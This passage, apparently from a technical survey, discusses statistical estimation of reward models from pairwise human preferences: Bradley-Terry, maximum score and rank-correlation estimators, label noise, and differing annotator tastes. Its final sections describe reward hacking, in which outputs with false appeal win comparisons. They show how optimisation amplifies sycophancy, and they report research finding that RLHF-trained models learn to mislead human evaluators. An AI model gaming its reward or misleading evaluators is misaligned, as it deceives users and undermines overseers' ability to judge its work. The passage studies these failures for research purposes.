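These formulas also describe a score equation that weights each prediction error by *g*(*T*). A comparison gets more weight when many others have similar reward differences, because there are more close neighbours with which it can swap ranks. The efficient weight, *F*′/[*F*(1 − *F*)], does not depend on how common a reward difference is. The two weights are proportional only by coincidence, which explains Sherman's finding that the estimator does not reach the semiparametric efficiency bound.

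When Bradley-Terry is correct, the efficient weight is constant, so any loss comes from an uneven *g*. In the previous section's three examples with different length distributions, the shuffled reward differences are uniform between −2 and 2, so rank correlation loses nothing beyond what is lost by not knowing the link. With normally distributed features, the variance of rank correlation is about 10 percent above the bound if the reward differences have a standard deviation of 1, and about 4 percent above it if the standard deviation is 2. The loss is larger when reward differences cluster. If half of them lie within 0.1 of zero and the rest are between 1 and 2 in size, with each half uniform over its range and features equally variable throughout, the variance is about 43 percent above the bound, because the estimator gives the second half only a tenth of the weight of the first.

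Standard errors require estimates of *V* and Δ. Because the criterion has no derivatives, the analyst changes the weights by a small step and measures how each comparison's contribution changes. Fan and colleagues show that the step should depend on the number of weights *p* as well as on *n*, and suggest making it proportional to (*p*/*n*)^(1/6).

They also study models with many weights. With *p* weights and *n* comparisons, the overall error is proportional to √(*p*/*n*), the best possible rate, but their guarantee for the normal approximation requires *n* to grow faster than *p*⁶. Doubling the number of weights would then take more than 64 times as many comparisons. This condition may not be necessary, but in their simulations the approximation did get worse quickly as *p* increased. Confidence intervals for a reward with dozens of weights therefore deserve less trust than the estimates.

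### Computation

A dataset of 64,000 comparisons with equal numbers of wins and losses has about a billion pairings. The analyst doesn't have to check them one by one. After sorting the comparisons by fitted difference and numbering them from the smallest, the AUC is

$$R_n(b)=\frac{(\text{sum of the ranks of the wins})-n_1(n_1+1)/2}{n_1n_0}.$$

In the five-comparison example at *v* = 400, the wins have ranks 2, 4 and 5, which gives (11 − 6)/6 = 5/6. Sorting 64,000 numbers takes on the order of a million steps. Jason Abrevaya used a search tree to get the same saving for outcomes with more than two values.

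The criterion is fast to evaluate but still hard to maximize because, like the maximum score, it is flat between jumps and can have several peaks. Shin and Todorov find the highest peak by mixed-integer programming, with one yes-or-no variable for each pairing. Their small example pairs one win with each of three losses, so there are eight possible combinations of correct and incorrect orderings. The solver first finds weights that order two of the three pairings correctly, including the first. It then shows that no solution with the first pairing misordered can do as well, even if the other variables can take fractional values, so it needs two linear programs instead of eight. If time runs out on a larger problem, the solver can still report how far its best solution might be from the maximum. But 1,000 comparisons can require 250,000 variables, compared with 1,000 for maximum score.

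Another option is to replace each step with a steep smooth curve, as in Horowitz's smoothed maximum score. Kallus notes that the smoothing only helps the optimizer here, since the expected criterion is already smooth. The smoothed criterion may still have several peaks.

A convex surrogate removes them. For example, the analyst can minimize log(1 + *e*^(−*u*)) summed over pairings, where *u* is the won comparison's fitted difference minus the lost one's. Kallus adapts this loss to train language models directly. However, it brings back the assumption that the analyst wanted to avoid. Given one win and one loss, the log-odds that comparison 1 is the win are

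$$L\big(F(d_1)\big)-L\big(F(d_2)\big),$$

where *L*(*p*) is the log-odds of *p*. The surrogate models this quantity as *d*₁ − *d*₂, up to scale, which is correct for every pairing only if the link is logistic. With elliptical features the direction of the weights is still right under any common link, for the same reason as in a Bradley-Terry fit. Otherwise the weights can be biased. In Kallus's simulations, a policy trained with this surrogate withstood small departures from the logistic link but did worse as they grew.

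*On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (2012) studies when a surrogate loss is consistent, meaning that minimizing it also maximizes the AUC. It concludes that this depends on the expected loss over the whole distribution, and that checking one pairing at a time is not enough. Even a consistent surrogate may give the wrong linear weights, because consistency is defined for scores that can be any function of the features. A cautious analyst can start from the surrogate's solution and then search for weights that give a higher AUC.

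### Random label flips

Some recorded choices are not what the annotator intended, for example because of a misclick. Let α₀ be the probability that a loss for the first response enters the data as a win, and α₁ the probability that a win enters as a loss. If these rates are the same for every comparison, the recorded probability of a win is

$$\alpha_0+(1-\alpha_0-\alpha_1)\,F(d).$$

*Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting* (Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton, 1998) analyses this model. The recorded probability still increases with the reward difference as long as α₀ + α₁ is below 1. The flips only change the common link, so maximum rank correlation remains consistent, even if the two rates differ and the analyst knows neither. However, with both rates at 10 percent, the link's slope shrinks by a fifth, which raises the estimator's variance by at least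 56 percent.

A Bradley-Terry fit is more fragile. *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis* (Hausman, 2001) reports that flipping as few as 2 percent of outcomes caused substantial bias in simulations of standard models. To see why, suppose half the comparisons have a two-point accuracy gap and equal lengths, and the other half have equal accuracy and a 200-word length gap. The reward differences are 4 and 1, respectively, and Bradley-Terry is correct apart from the flips.

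| Flip rate (both directions) | Win rate, accuracy gap | Win rate, length gap | Fitted value of a point (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.2% | 73.1% | 400 |
| 2% | 96.3% | 72.2% | 341 |
| 5% | 93.4% | 70.8% | 299 |

Flipped labels distort the log-odds most in lopsided comparisons, where even a few wins for the worse response reduce them greatly. Here, the lopsided comparisons are the ones that reveal the weight on accuracy. But equal win rates still imply equal reward differences, so methods that assume only that all comparisons share the same link function still converge to the right weights.

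Maximum score remains consistent under flips only if they leave every majority unchanged, which for constant rates generally means that α₀ equals α₁. Suppose an interface preselects the response shown first, and 10 percent of annotators who prefer the other one forget to change the selection. The first response's recorded win rate is then 0.1 + 0.9·*F*(*d*), which equals one half when that response is worse by 0.22, or about 45 words. If the interface always shows the response with a one-point accuracy advantage first, maximum score converges to 445 words instead of 400. Rank correlation cannot estimate *v* from those data, because a constant accuracy gap cancels out of every pairing of comparisons. If the gap varies enough, rank correlation converges to 400 words without any correction.

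Shuffling the display order solves the problem for maximum score because it makes both flip rates 5 percent. The shuffling has to happen before annotators see the responses, because reordering the finished dataset cannot undo their mistakes.

The analyst can also estimate the flip rates. Hausman and his coauthors did this for job changes in a US household survey. Using a probit model with flip rates, they estimated that the survey recorded a change for 6 percent of people who had kept their jobs and missed 31 percent of actual changes. When they instead used rank correlation and then fitted an increasing curve to the outcomes, the estimates were 4 and 40 percent. Most of the weights were also similar, and Hausman suggests that the parametric model may be good enough in many applications. For preference data collected in random order, the parametric model would be Bradley-Terry with one added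 flip rate. Estimating that rate without assuming a link function requires pairs in which one option is so much better that a choice of the other is almost certainly a flip.

Maximum score is the better choice when flip rates vary between comparisons. Suppose annotators misclick on 20 percent of coding comparisons and 5 percent of all others, equally in both directions. The majority still favours the better response in every comparison, so maximum score remains valid. But the comparisons no longer share a common link, which can bias the rank correlation. The analyst can avoid this bias by pairing coding comparisons only with each other.

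## Annotators who differ in reliability or in taste

Annotators can differ in how reliably they pick the response with the higher reward and in which response they find more rewarding. An anonymous dataset mixes their choices together. If tastes differ, there is no single true reward, and most authors aim instead for the mean of the annotators' rewards for each response.

The table shows which estimators recover the reward weights up to scale (in the last two rows, the average weights) when rewards are linear and the features vary enough. The common-link estimators are maximum rank correlation and those that fit an unknown link function, such as Klein and Spady's estimator.

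| How annotators differ | Assumption that pooled choices satisfy | Bradley-Terry | Common-link estimators | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability, with random assignment to pairs | Common link | Only in special cases, such as elliptical features | Yes | Yes |
| Reliability, tied to the prompt | Median | Not in general | Not in general | Yes |
| Taste, spread symmetrically around an average | Median, for the average reward | Not in general | Not in general | Yes |
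| Taste, skewed | Neither | Not in general | Not in general | Not in general |

### Differences in reliability

Suppose all annotators share one reward function, and annotator *i* picks the first response with probability Λ(σᵢ*d*), where Λ is the logistic curve and σᵢ measures the annotator's reliability. If the developer assigns comparisons at random, the pooled win rate is

$$\bar F(d) = E\big[\Lambda(\sigma_i d)\big].$$

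This average of increasing curves is itself increasing and is the same for every pair, so the common-link assumption holds. But the average is generally not logistic. Suppose half the annotators are careful (σ = 3) and half are careless (σ = 1/3). Together they choose the better response 76.8 percent of the time at a reward difference of 1 and 89.6 percent at a difference of 4. The log-odds are 1.19 and 2.15, so a Bradley-Terry fit estimates the second difference as only 1.8 times the first, instead of four times. If the larger difference comes from two points of accuracy and the smaller from 200 words of length, the fit equates a point of accuracy with 180 words instead of 400.

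Random assignment matters because many developers send hard items to experts. Suppose experts, with σ = 2, label all pairs that differ by a point of accuracy, and ordinary annotators, with σ = 1, label the rest. A response that is a point more accurate and 300 words longer has a reward advantage of 0.5, and experts choose it 73 percent of the time. Ordinary annotators choose the shorter of two equally accurate responses 73 percent of the time when it is 200 words shorter. An analyst who assumes a common link would treat these two advantages as equal and infer that a point of accuracy is worth 500 words. The maximum score estimator still converges to the true value of 400 words, because both groups choose the better response more than half the time.

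Sending certain prompts to experts does not bias linear weights if the feature differences have the same distribution for every group of annotators. The features then contain no information about who labelled the pair, so the pooled curve is again the same for all pairs.

A developer who knows something about the annotators can model their reliability. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, make σ a function of annotator characteristics such as education, and estimate it together with a linear reward. The likelihood is concave in each set of parameters when the other is fixed, but not in both together, so their algorithm alternates between the two. It also produces confidence intervals for the rewards, so a developer can select the response with the highest lower confidence limit and avoid responses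 that score well only because the estimate is uncertain.

The method still assumes logistic noise for each annotator, and the analyst must know part of the reliability function in advance to fix the scale and sign of the rewards. Otherwise, reversing the sign of every σ and every reward would turn reliable annotators into adversarial ones without changing any choice probability.

Adversarial annotators, who have a negative σ, can violate even the median assumption. Suppose 80 percent of annotators have σ = 1 and 20 percent have σ = −5. At a reward difference of 2, annotators choose the better response 70 percent of the time. At a difference of 0.2, they choose it only 49.4 percent of the time, because the honest annotators are nearly indifferent while the adversarial ones still choose the worse response 73 percent of the time.

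MixDPO, a 2026 method for training language models directly on comparisons, estimates how sensitivity to reward differences varies across the population, without using annotator characteristics. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) warns against reading a fitted scale as annotation noise, since disagreement may come from people wanting different things.

### Tastes spread symmetrically around an average

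Suppose each annotator has a personal weight vector β = *w̄* + *e*, where *w̄* is the population average and *e* is the annotator's deviation from it. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that if *e* and −*e* are equally likely, maximum score, which the paper calls the sign estimator, recovers the ordering by average reward.

For a pair with feature differences *z*, let *t* = *w̄*·*z* be the difference in average reward. With logistic noise, the first response wins with probability

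$$g_z(t) = E\big[\Lambda(t + e\cdot z)\big].$$

This increases with *t*. At *t* = 0 it equals one half, because Λ(*u*) + Λ(−*u*) = 1 and the deviations *e*·*z* and −*e*·*z* are equally likely. So the first response wins a majority exactly when its average reward is higher. The median assumption therefore holds for the average reward, and the earlier proof for maximum score applies.

The curve *g* depends on *z*, so the common-link assumption generally fails. Suppose every annotator puts a weight of 2 on accuracy, but half ignore length and half subtract 1 per hundred words. The average weights are 2 and −0.5, which again makes a point of accuracy worth 400 words. When the response that is one point more accurate is also 400 words longer, half the annotators favour it by 2 and half oppose it by 2, so the vote is even and maximum score finds the right value. When it is only 300 words longer,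 it wins 57.5 percent of the time, as often as an equally accurate response that is 62 words shorter. Matching those win rates values the point at 362 words. When the lengths are equal, the more accurate response wins 88 percent of the time. No length advantage between equally accurate responses can match that, because half the annotators ignore length, which keeps the win rate from exceeding 75 percent.

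Normally distributed features, which protect a Bradley-Terry fit under a common link, don't protect it here. Aouad and colleagues show that with such features the fitted weights are proportional to

$$E_\beta\big[\omega(\beta)\,\beta\big], \qquad \omega(\beta)=E_z\big[\Lambda'(\beta\cdot z)\big].$$

The slope Λ′ is largest near an even split, so the fit gives annotators with weak preferences more weight relative to the strength of their preferences. In the example, suppose accuracy differences have a standard deviation of one point, length differences have a standard deviation of 300 words, and the two are uncorrelated. The annotators who ignore length then get 1.5 times the weight of the others, and the fit converges to 505 words.

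Annotators with extremely strong preferences keep some influence, but past a certain point, stronger preferences don't increase it. As β grows, ω(β) shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of β, so the product of the two levels off at a constant. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they say that these annotators lose all influence.

Their result for nonlinear rewards also needs more care than the linear one. They assume that annotators' rewards for each response are symmetric around the average, but the proof requires symmetric reward differences. Suppose three equal groups deviate from the average by −1, 0 and 1 on the first response and by 0, 1 and −1 on the second. Each set of deviations is symmetric, but the differences, −1, −1 and 2, are not. If the two responses have equal average rewards, the first wins only 47 percent of the time.

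For linear rewards, Aouad and colleagues prove that the angle between the estimated and true average weights shrinks at the cube-root rate, up to logarithmic factors. They compute the estimate with a smooth curve that steepens during training, much as Horowitz's smoothed estimator uses a shrinking bandwidth.

*The Sign Estimator* tested its method on 200 simulated people. GPT-4o-mini, given a summary of a real person's survey answers, estimated that person's probability of preferring each response in 43,834 pairs. The paper then fitted a weight vector with 2,880 features to each simulated person and generated training labels from those weights. With 200,000 comparisons, the sign estimator reduced the angular error from 63 to 41 degrees. The share of pairs ordered differently from the average reward fell from about 12 percent to 8. The design didn't force the tastes to be symmetric, so the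 improvement doesn't depend on exact symmetry. An error of 41 degrees is still large, though, and simulated people may differ from real ones. The later conference version also reports better predictions than the standard method on real human-feedback datasets.

### Skewed tastes

Suppose 60 percent of annotators value response A over B by 2, and 40 percent value B over A by 4. With logistic noise, A wins

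$$0.6\,\Lambda(2)+0.4\,\Lambda(-4)=0.6\times 0.881+0.4\times 0.018=53.6\%$$

of comparisons. But the average reward of A minus that of B is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, so average reward favours B. If the minority valued B by 400 instead of 4, A would still win 52.8 percent of the time.

More data on this pair cannot reveal the problem. If every annotator valued A over B by 0.14, A would also win 53.6 percent of comparisons, and the average reward would favour A. Any method that uses only anonymous choices must give the same answer for both populations, so it is wrong about one of them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves this impossibility for any continuous choice model with at least two responses and two types of annotator.

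If rewards are linear in shared features, there is a partial way out. The win rate for feature differences *z* is *E*[*F*(β·*z*)], and its slope at *z* = 0 is

$$F'(0)\,E[\beta].$$

Comparisons between nearly identical responses therefore identify the average weights up to scale even when tastes are skewed, provided that every annotator has the same noise distribution. Suppose two responses differ in the same way as A and B, but with feature differences one tenth as large. The reward differences are then 0.2 for the majority and −0.4 for the minority, and the response resembling B wins 51 percent of the time. But detecting that lead with 80 percent probability takes about 21,000 comparisons, and the linear reward has to be accurate for very small differences.

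When annotators differ, a Bradley-Terry fit with a separate score for each response still ranks responses by average win rate, as it does with a common link. But if they differ in taste, that ranking can depend on how often each response appears. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types of annotator give three responses rewards of (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4). The second response has the highest average reward. The fit ranks it first when the third response makes up 2 percent of the sampled responses, but ranks the first response highest when the third makes up 4 percent.

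Ranking by average win rate can also favour compromises. In another of their examples, one third of annotators strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but they win 50.3 percent of comparisons against either alternative, so they rank first.

Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards by political group for 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 of these questions, changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative could change the ranking of answers by average win rate. Because the surveys asked people to choose among fixed answers, the figure is only a rough guide to how often this happens with language-model responses.

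### Repeated labels from the same annotator

Annotator identities help separate persistent differences in taste from noise. In the 60/40 example, two different annotators disagree about A and B 49.7 percent of the time. If one annotator judges the pair twice, with fresh noise each time, the answers differ only 14 percent of the time. In the population where everyone values A 0.14 more than B, both rates are 49.7 percent.

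*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that the gap between the two rates measures persistent disagreement: it equals exactly twice the variance, across annotators, of their individual probabilities of choosing A. This requires each annotator's two answers to be independent. An annotator who remembers the first answer would make tastes look more fixed than they are.

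Repeated labels cannot show whether annotators had any preference. An evenly split vote may come from people who would have called the responses equal if the interface had allowed it. Saravanan and colleagues show that letting annotators abstain makes the share of such cases identifiable.

Identities also allow each annotator to have a personal bias. Suppose every comparison sets a response with citations against one without, and annotators differ in how much they like citations. Annotator *i* chooses the cited response when

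$$w\cdot z + c_i + u \ge 0,$$

where *c*ᵢ is the annotator's taste for citations and *u* is noise. In 1987 Manski proposed the conditional maximum score estimator for repeated choices of this kind. With two comparisons per annotator, and *y* equal to 1 when the cited response wins and 0 otherwise, it maximizes

$$\sum_i (y_{i1}-y_{i2})\;\mathrm{sign}\big[b\cdot(z_{i1}-z_{i2})\big].$$

Annotators who made the same choice both times contribute nothing. For the others, the weights should give the larger value of *b*·*z* to the comparison that the cited response won. The bias *c*ᵢ is the same in both comparisons, so it can't change which one favours the cited response more. Suppose the cited response is a point more accurate and 100 words longer in the first comparison, but equally accurate and 100 words longer in the second. Leaving citations aside, the reward differences are 1.5 and −0.5. An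 annotator who picks the cited response only once is more likely to pick it in the first comparison, however much they like or dislike citations. With logistic noise, the odds are *e*² to 1, or about 7 to 1.

The noise must have the same distribution in both of an annotator's comparisons, but it can differ between annotators. The method therefore also works when experts label the hard items, as long as each annotator is equally reliable on everything they label. Its drawbacks are that the error shrinks only at the cube-root rate and that it assumes the same weights *w* for everyone. It also doesn't estimate the average taste for citations.

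With richer data, the analyst can recover average reward even when tastes are skewed. Shirali and colleagues consider a dataset in which one annotator of every type labels every pair. Under Bradley-Terry noise, the odds that they unanimously choose the first response, rather than unanimously choosing the second, are

$$\prod_u \frac{\Lambda(d_u)}{\Lambda(-d_u)} = \exp\Big(\sum_u d_u\Big),$$

where *d*ᵤ is the reward difference for type *u*. The unanimous choices therefore follow a Bradley-Terry model whose reward difference is the average multiplied by the number of types. In the 60/40 example, a panel of three people who prefer A and two who prefer B has a total reward difference of −2, so unanimous verdicts favour B by about 7 to 1.

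Such a panel would agree only about once in 540 attempts. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no consistent loss function that trains the language model directly on these labels can use the pairs on which the types disagree. Fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging them avoids discarding those pairs, but requires training more models.

### Random coefficients and choices among three responses

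Econometricians often model differences in taste with a random-coefficient model, which treats the weights β as random draws from a population distribution. With logistic noise, the first response then wins with probability *E*[Λ(β·*z*)]. An analyst who could recover the distribution of β would know the average reward and how strongly tastes differ.

One two-way choice per person is not enough to learn how tastes vary across people. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves this simply with a population in which half the people have weights β and the other half have −β. Every pair then splits evenly, whatever β is. More generally, Λ(*u*) − ½ changes sign when *u* does, so its expansion around zero contains only odd powers. Two-way choices can therefore reveal the mean of β through this expansion, but not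 its variance.

Choices among three responses can distinguish annotators with opposing tastes from indifferent ones when pairwise comparisons cannot. Suppose half the annotators give three responses rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly, as it would if everyone were indifferent. But when annotators pick the best of all three, with standard Gumbel errors, they pick the second response 12 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they were indifferent.

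Chidambaram and colleagues restate a 2012 theorem by Fox and coauthors that one choice per person, among three or more options, identifies the whole distribution of reward weights β across people. The features must vary freely around zero and be unrelated to people's tastes, and the distribution's tails can't be too heavy. Two-way choices also suffice if each person makes many of them, but the number per person has to grow with the number of reward weights.

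They tested the idea on three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, using a method that sorts annotators into types and trains a language model for each type. When each person made only one choice, accuracy for the two opposite personalities was 51.5 and 55.0 percent with two-way choices, and 58.4 percent for both with three-way choices. Models trained with the true types reached 76.0 and 77.3 percent, so much of the practical problem remained unsolved despite identification in theory.

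*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for rewards that are jointly normal across the population. The model allows correlated tastes, so people who like one response may tend to like another. With three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations produce the same two-way win rates, even after fixing the origin and scale. For example, suppose A, B and C have the same average reward. Every pair then splits evenly whatever the correlations are. But if everyone values A and B almost identically, C is the best of the three for half the population, whereas with independent and equally variable tastes it is best for a third.

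Adding best-of-three choices identifies all the means and correlations. The proof first recovers the probability of every ranking from

$$P(A > B > C) = P(B > C) - P(B \text{ is best of three}).$$

With three responses, only two independent reward differences matter, so each annotator corresponds to a point in a plane. Three lines, one for each pair of responses, divide the plane into six wedges, one for each ranking. After rescaling the plane so that the normal distribution is circular, the pairwise win rates give each line's distance from the distribution's centre, and the ranking probabilities give the angles between the lines. These distances and angles determine the distribution, and applying the same argument to overlapping triples extends the result to any number of responses.

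In this model, pairwise comparisons still show which response has the higher average reward, because normal distributions are symmetric. Best-of-three choices also show the sizes of the differences and the correlations, which a developer needs to predict one person's preferences from their earlier choices.

### Response times

Response times can show how strongly people prefer the response they choose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, evidence accumulates as a random walk whose drift *v* is the annotator's reward difference between the two responses. The annotator chooses when the walk reaches *b* or −*b*. The probability of choosing the first response is Λ(2*bv*), which is a Bradley-Terry model, and stronger preferences lead to faster decisions. In the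 60/40 example, with *b* = ½, the people who prefer B would decide 37 percent faster on average.

The method uses a function of the response time that, for a known threshold *b*, has an expected value of exactly *v* when multiplied by +1 or −1 for the choice. Averaging this product over annotators gives the average reward difference, even if tastes are skewed and each anonymous person makes only one choice. The method estimates *b* from the fastest responses. On data about choices between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones, it did as well as a method given the threshold, while the estimate from choices alone remained biased.

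The standard datasets for training language models don't record response times. Even if they did, much of that time would go to reading, which varies with the length of the responses, so an analyst would have to separate reading time from deciding time. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use response times for another purpose, to help a transformer infer a new annotator's weights from a few examples.

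### Whether average reward is the right target

Shirali and colleagues defend averaging with a theorem. Choices determine each type's reward only up to a constant, so a sensible method of combining rewards should rank responses the same way whatever the constants are. Under regularity conditions, only weighted sums do this, and weighting everyone equally is the natural choice.

The argument requires reward differences to be comparable between people, but choices alone reveal only the product of an annotator's reliability and reward difference. In the 60/40 example, the minority's difference of 4 may mean that they care twice as much as the majority, or that they care equally and choose more consistently. In the second case, putting everyone on the same scale gives an average of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, which favours A. Knowing who made each choice doesn't distinguish the two cases. Echenique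 and colleagues use response times to measure the strength of preference, but they assume that everyone has the same decision threshold. A hasty annotator with a low threshold would seem to have stronger preferences.

MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method, is designed to protect the worst-off group by maximizing the lowest reward of any group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF served a minority poorly when that group made up less than about 20 percent of annotators, because the group's reward model had too little data. SharedRep-RLHF addresses this by learning some features from all groups together. Both methods require knowing or inferring which group each annotator belongs to.

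The lowest reward also depends on the arbitrary constants. If B has reward zero for everyone in the 60/40 example, A gives the minority −4, so the rule selects B. If A has reward zero for everyone, B gives the majority −2, so the rule selects A. Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimize the largest regret, where regret is a group's loss relative to its own best policy. The constants cancel in that comparison, but the groups' reward scales must still be comparable.

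| Target in the 60/40 example | Best policy, ignoring the penalty for drift |
|---|---|
| Majority choice | Always A |
| Average reward, taking the scales as given | Always B |
| Average reward, with equal scales for both groups | Always A |
| Smallest maximum regret, taking the scales as given | A one third of the time, B two thirds |

Another response is to keep average reward as the standard and choose a method that limits the worst-case loss. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that Nash learning, which trains a policy on predicted win rates instead of a single reward, achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee. The usual method of fitting a Bradley-Terry reward and training on it does worse, and its loss has no upper limit if the developer doesn't draw the responses in each pair independently from the same distribution. But the paper calls high average utility "necessary,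 but not sufficient" for a population with different tastes. Shirali and colleagues regard the choice of target as a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

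## Annotators judging outputs that mislead them

Whatever target a developer chooses, annotators can report only how good a response seems to them. A reward-hacked output is a response that scores well with the reward model or the annotator without being good, such as a wrong answer with an invented quotation. To describe its effect, let *b* be the annotators' misperception of a response, which depends on the response itself. An annotator then picks the first response when

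$$r_1 + b_1 + \varepsilon_1 > r_2 + b_2 + \varepsilon_2 .$$

Annotators perceive a reward of *r* + *b*, where *r* is the true reward and *b* is the response's false appeal. If the remaining noise has median zero, most comparisons favor the response with the higher perceived reward. The worse response therefore wins most comparisons when its advantage in *b* is larger than its disadvantage in *r*. In that case, the median-zero assumption fails for the true reward.

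When outputs mislead annotators, perceived reward *r* + *b* replaces true reward *r* in every formula of the earlier sections, where *b* is the misperception. Bradley-Terry, maximum rank correlation, maximum score and the estimators that fit the link all converge to perceived reward, each under the same conditions as before. Comparisons cannot separate *r* from *b*, because any other reward function *r*′ with misperception *r* + *b* − *r*′ produces the same win rates.

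Suppose again that a point of accuracy adds 2 to the true reward and a hundred words subtract 0.5, but each hundred words also make the response seem 0.2 better than it is. Annotators then act as if a hundred words subtracted only 0.3, so a point of accuracy seems worth 667 words instead of 400. Tests of the noise assumption can't detect this shared bias, and shuffling the order of the responses doesn't remove it, because it depends on their content.

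Hacking may instead make a response harder to judge without making it look better. The table compares the two effects when an honest response's true reward is 1 higher than a hacked one's and the noise is logistic. The last column gives the number of comparisons at which the 95 percent margin of error equals the amount by which the honest response's win rate exceeds one half.

| Effect of hacking | Perceived advantage of the honest response | Honest response wins | Comparisons needed |
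|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 73% | 18 |
| Noise five times larger | 1 | 55% | 390 |
| False appeal of 1.5 | −0.5 | 38% | No number is enough |

With larger noise, the median assumption still holds, so maximum score ranks the honest response first, but it needs about 390 comparisons instead of 18. With false appeal, the hacked response wins 62 percent of the time, and more data makes the wrong ranking more likely. After 390 comparisons, the chance that a majority favours the honest response is below one in a million. The win rate does not reveal the error, because a response that was truly better by 0.5 would also win 62 percent of the time.

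### How optimisation multiplies a false appeal

A small error in the reward model can greatly change what the language model produces. Suppose the language model writes the hacked response 10 percent of the time and the honest one otherwise, and the reward model scores the hacked one 0.5 higher. If the developer samples *N* responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the hacked response is kept if it appears at least once, which has probability 1 − 0.9^*N*. Training with penalty strength τ multiplies the odds of the hacked response by exp(0.5/τ).

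| Use of the reward model | Share of hacked responses |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Best of 4 | 34% |
| Best of 16 | 81% |
| Best of 64 | 99.9% |
| Training with τ = 1 | 15% |
| Training with τ = 0.25 | 45% |
| Training with τ = 0.1 | 94% |

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this mechanism for sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's belief even when it is false. They compare responses that agree with a false belief with responses that correct it. If the link used for fitting is the right one, the average gap in learned reward between the two groups equals

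$$E\big[F^{-1}(p)\big],$$

where *p* is the rate at which an agreeing response beats a correcting one, and the average runs over pairs with one of each. Annotators' bias towards agreement therefore passes into the reward under any such link. When Bradley-Terry doesn't fit the win rates exactly, a positive average still implies a positive gap, provided that it is large relative to the model's errors on these pairs.

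The average log-odds can differ in sign from the majority preference in most pairs. Suppose each pair contains one response that agrees with the user and one that corrects them, and the agreeing response wins 60 percent of the time in nine out of ten pairs and 1 percent of the time in the tenth. Its log-odds are 0.41 in the nine pairs and −4.60 in the tenth, so the average is about −0.09. The learned reward therefore slightly favours correction, although annotators favour agreement in most pairs. Weak optimisation then reduces sycophancy. Strong optimisation depends on the highest-scoring responses, so a few very appealing agreeing responses can reverse the effect.

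Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Selecting the best of *N* responses made agreement with the mistake more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

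### Outputs unlike those compared

Optimisation causes a separate problem even when annotators judge every comparison correctly. The best of 100 responses usually comes from about the top 1 percent of scores. Two ordinary samples both fall in that range only once in 10,000 pairs, or about six times in a dataset of 64,000 comparisons. The data therefore contain very little about the responses the developer will actually use, a problem statisticians call a loss of support.

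Without an assumed functional form for the reward, comparisons provide no information about responses unlike any that annotators saw. Similarly, a link function estimated from the data is undetermined beyond the observed range of reward differences. A parametric reward model still scores unfamiliar responses because it can compute a weighted sum of features for any response. Fitting a linear reward by maximum score removes the logistic assumption, but the reward extrapolates just as far and the linear assumption is no better justified.

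Suppose that in another task, quality rises by 0.5 per hundred words up to 600 words and falls at the same rate afterwards. Every response in the dataset has fewer than 500 words. A linear reward fits these data perfectly and correctly gives a 500-word response 2.5, but it gives a 2,000-word response 10 when the true reward is −4. No comparison in the dataset contradicts the fit, so neither a larger dataset of the same kind nor a test of the noise assumption would reveal the mistake.

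Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the best-known measurements of this effect in 2023. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises their result, the score from a learned reward kept rising as optimisation against it continued, while the true score peaked and then fell. The "true" score came from another reward model that stood in for human judges, so the experiment measures only errors in learning the reward and not errors in human perception.

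The penalty for drifting from the reference policy limits the loss of support, but it also limits improvement. Another remedy is to collect comparisons on the outputs the optimiser reaches. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) studies the same problem for simulators of physical tasks. A simulator can be 99 percent accurate on average and still fail at one step that the optimiser learns to visit repeatedly. The paper's method alternates between finding the policy that most exposes the simulator's errors and collecting data where that policy goes, which reduced prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The paper proposes the same approach for learned rewards, but its experiments cover only control tasks.

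For reward models, this means asking annotators to compare outputs from the current policy. New comparisons would correct the 2,000-word error, because annotators can see that such a response is too long, but they would not correct a false appeal. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to check an optimised model with held-out human judgments, among other tests. Those judgments have the same limitation if they come from the same kind of annotator.

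### Evidence that training misleads annotators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured whether training a model on human approval makes people worse at judging its outputs. The study used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could consult the story, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model of similar size wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one. For each task's 250 questions, the evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

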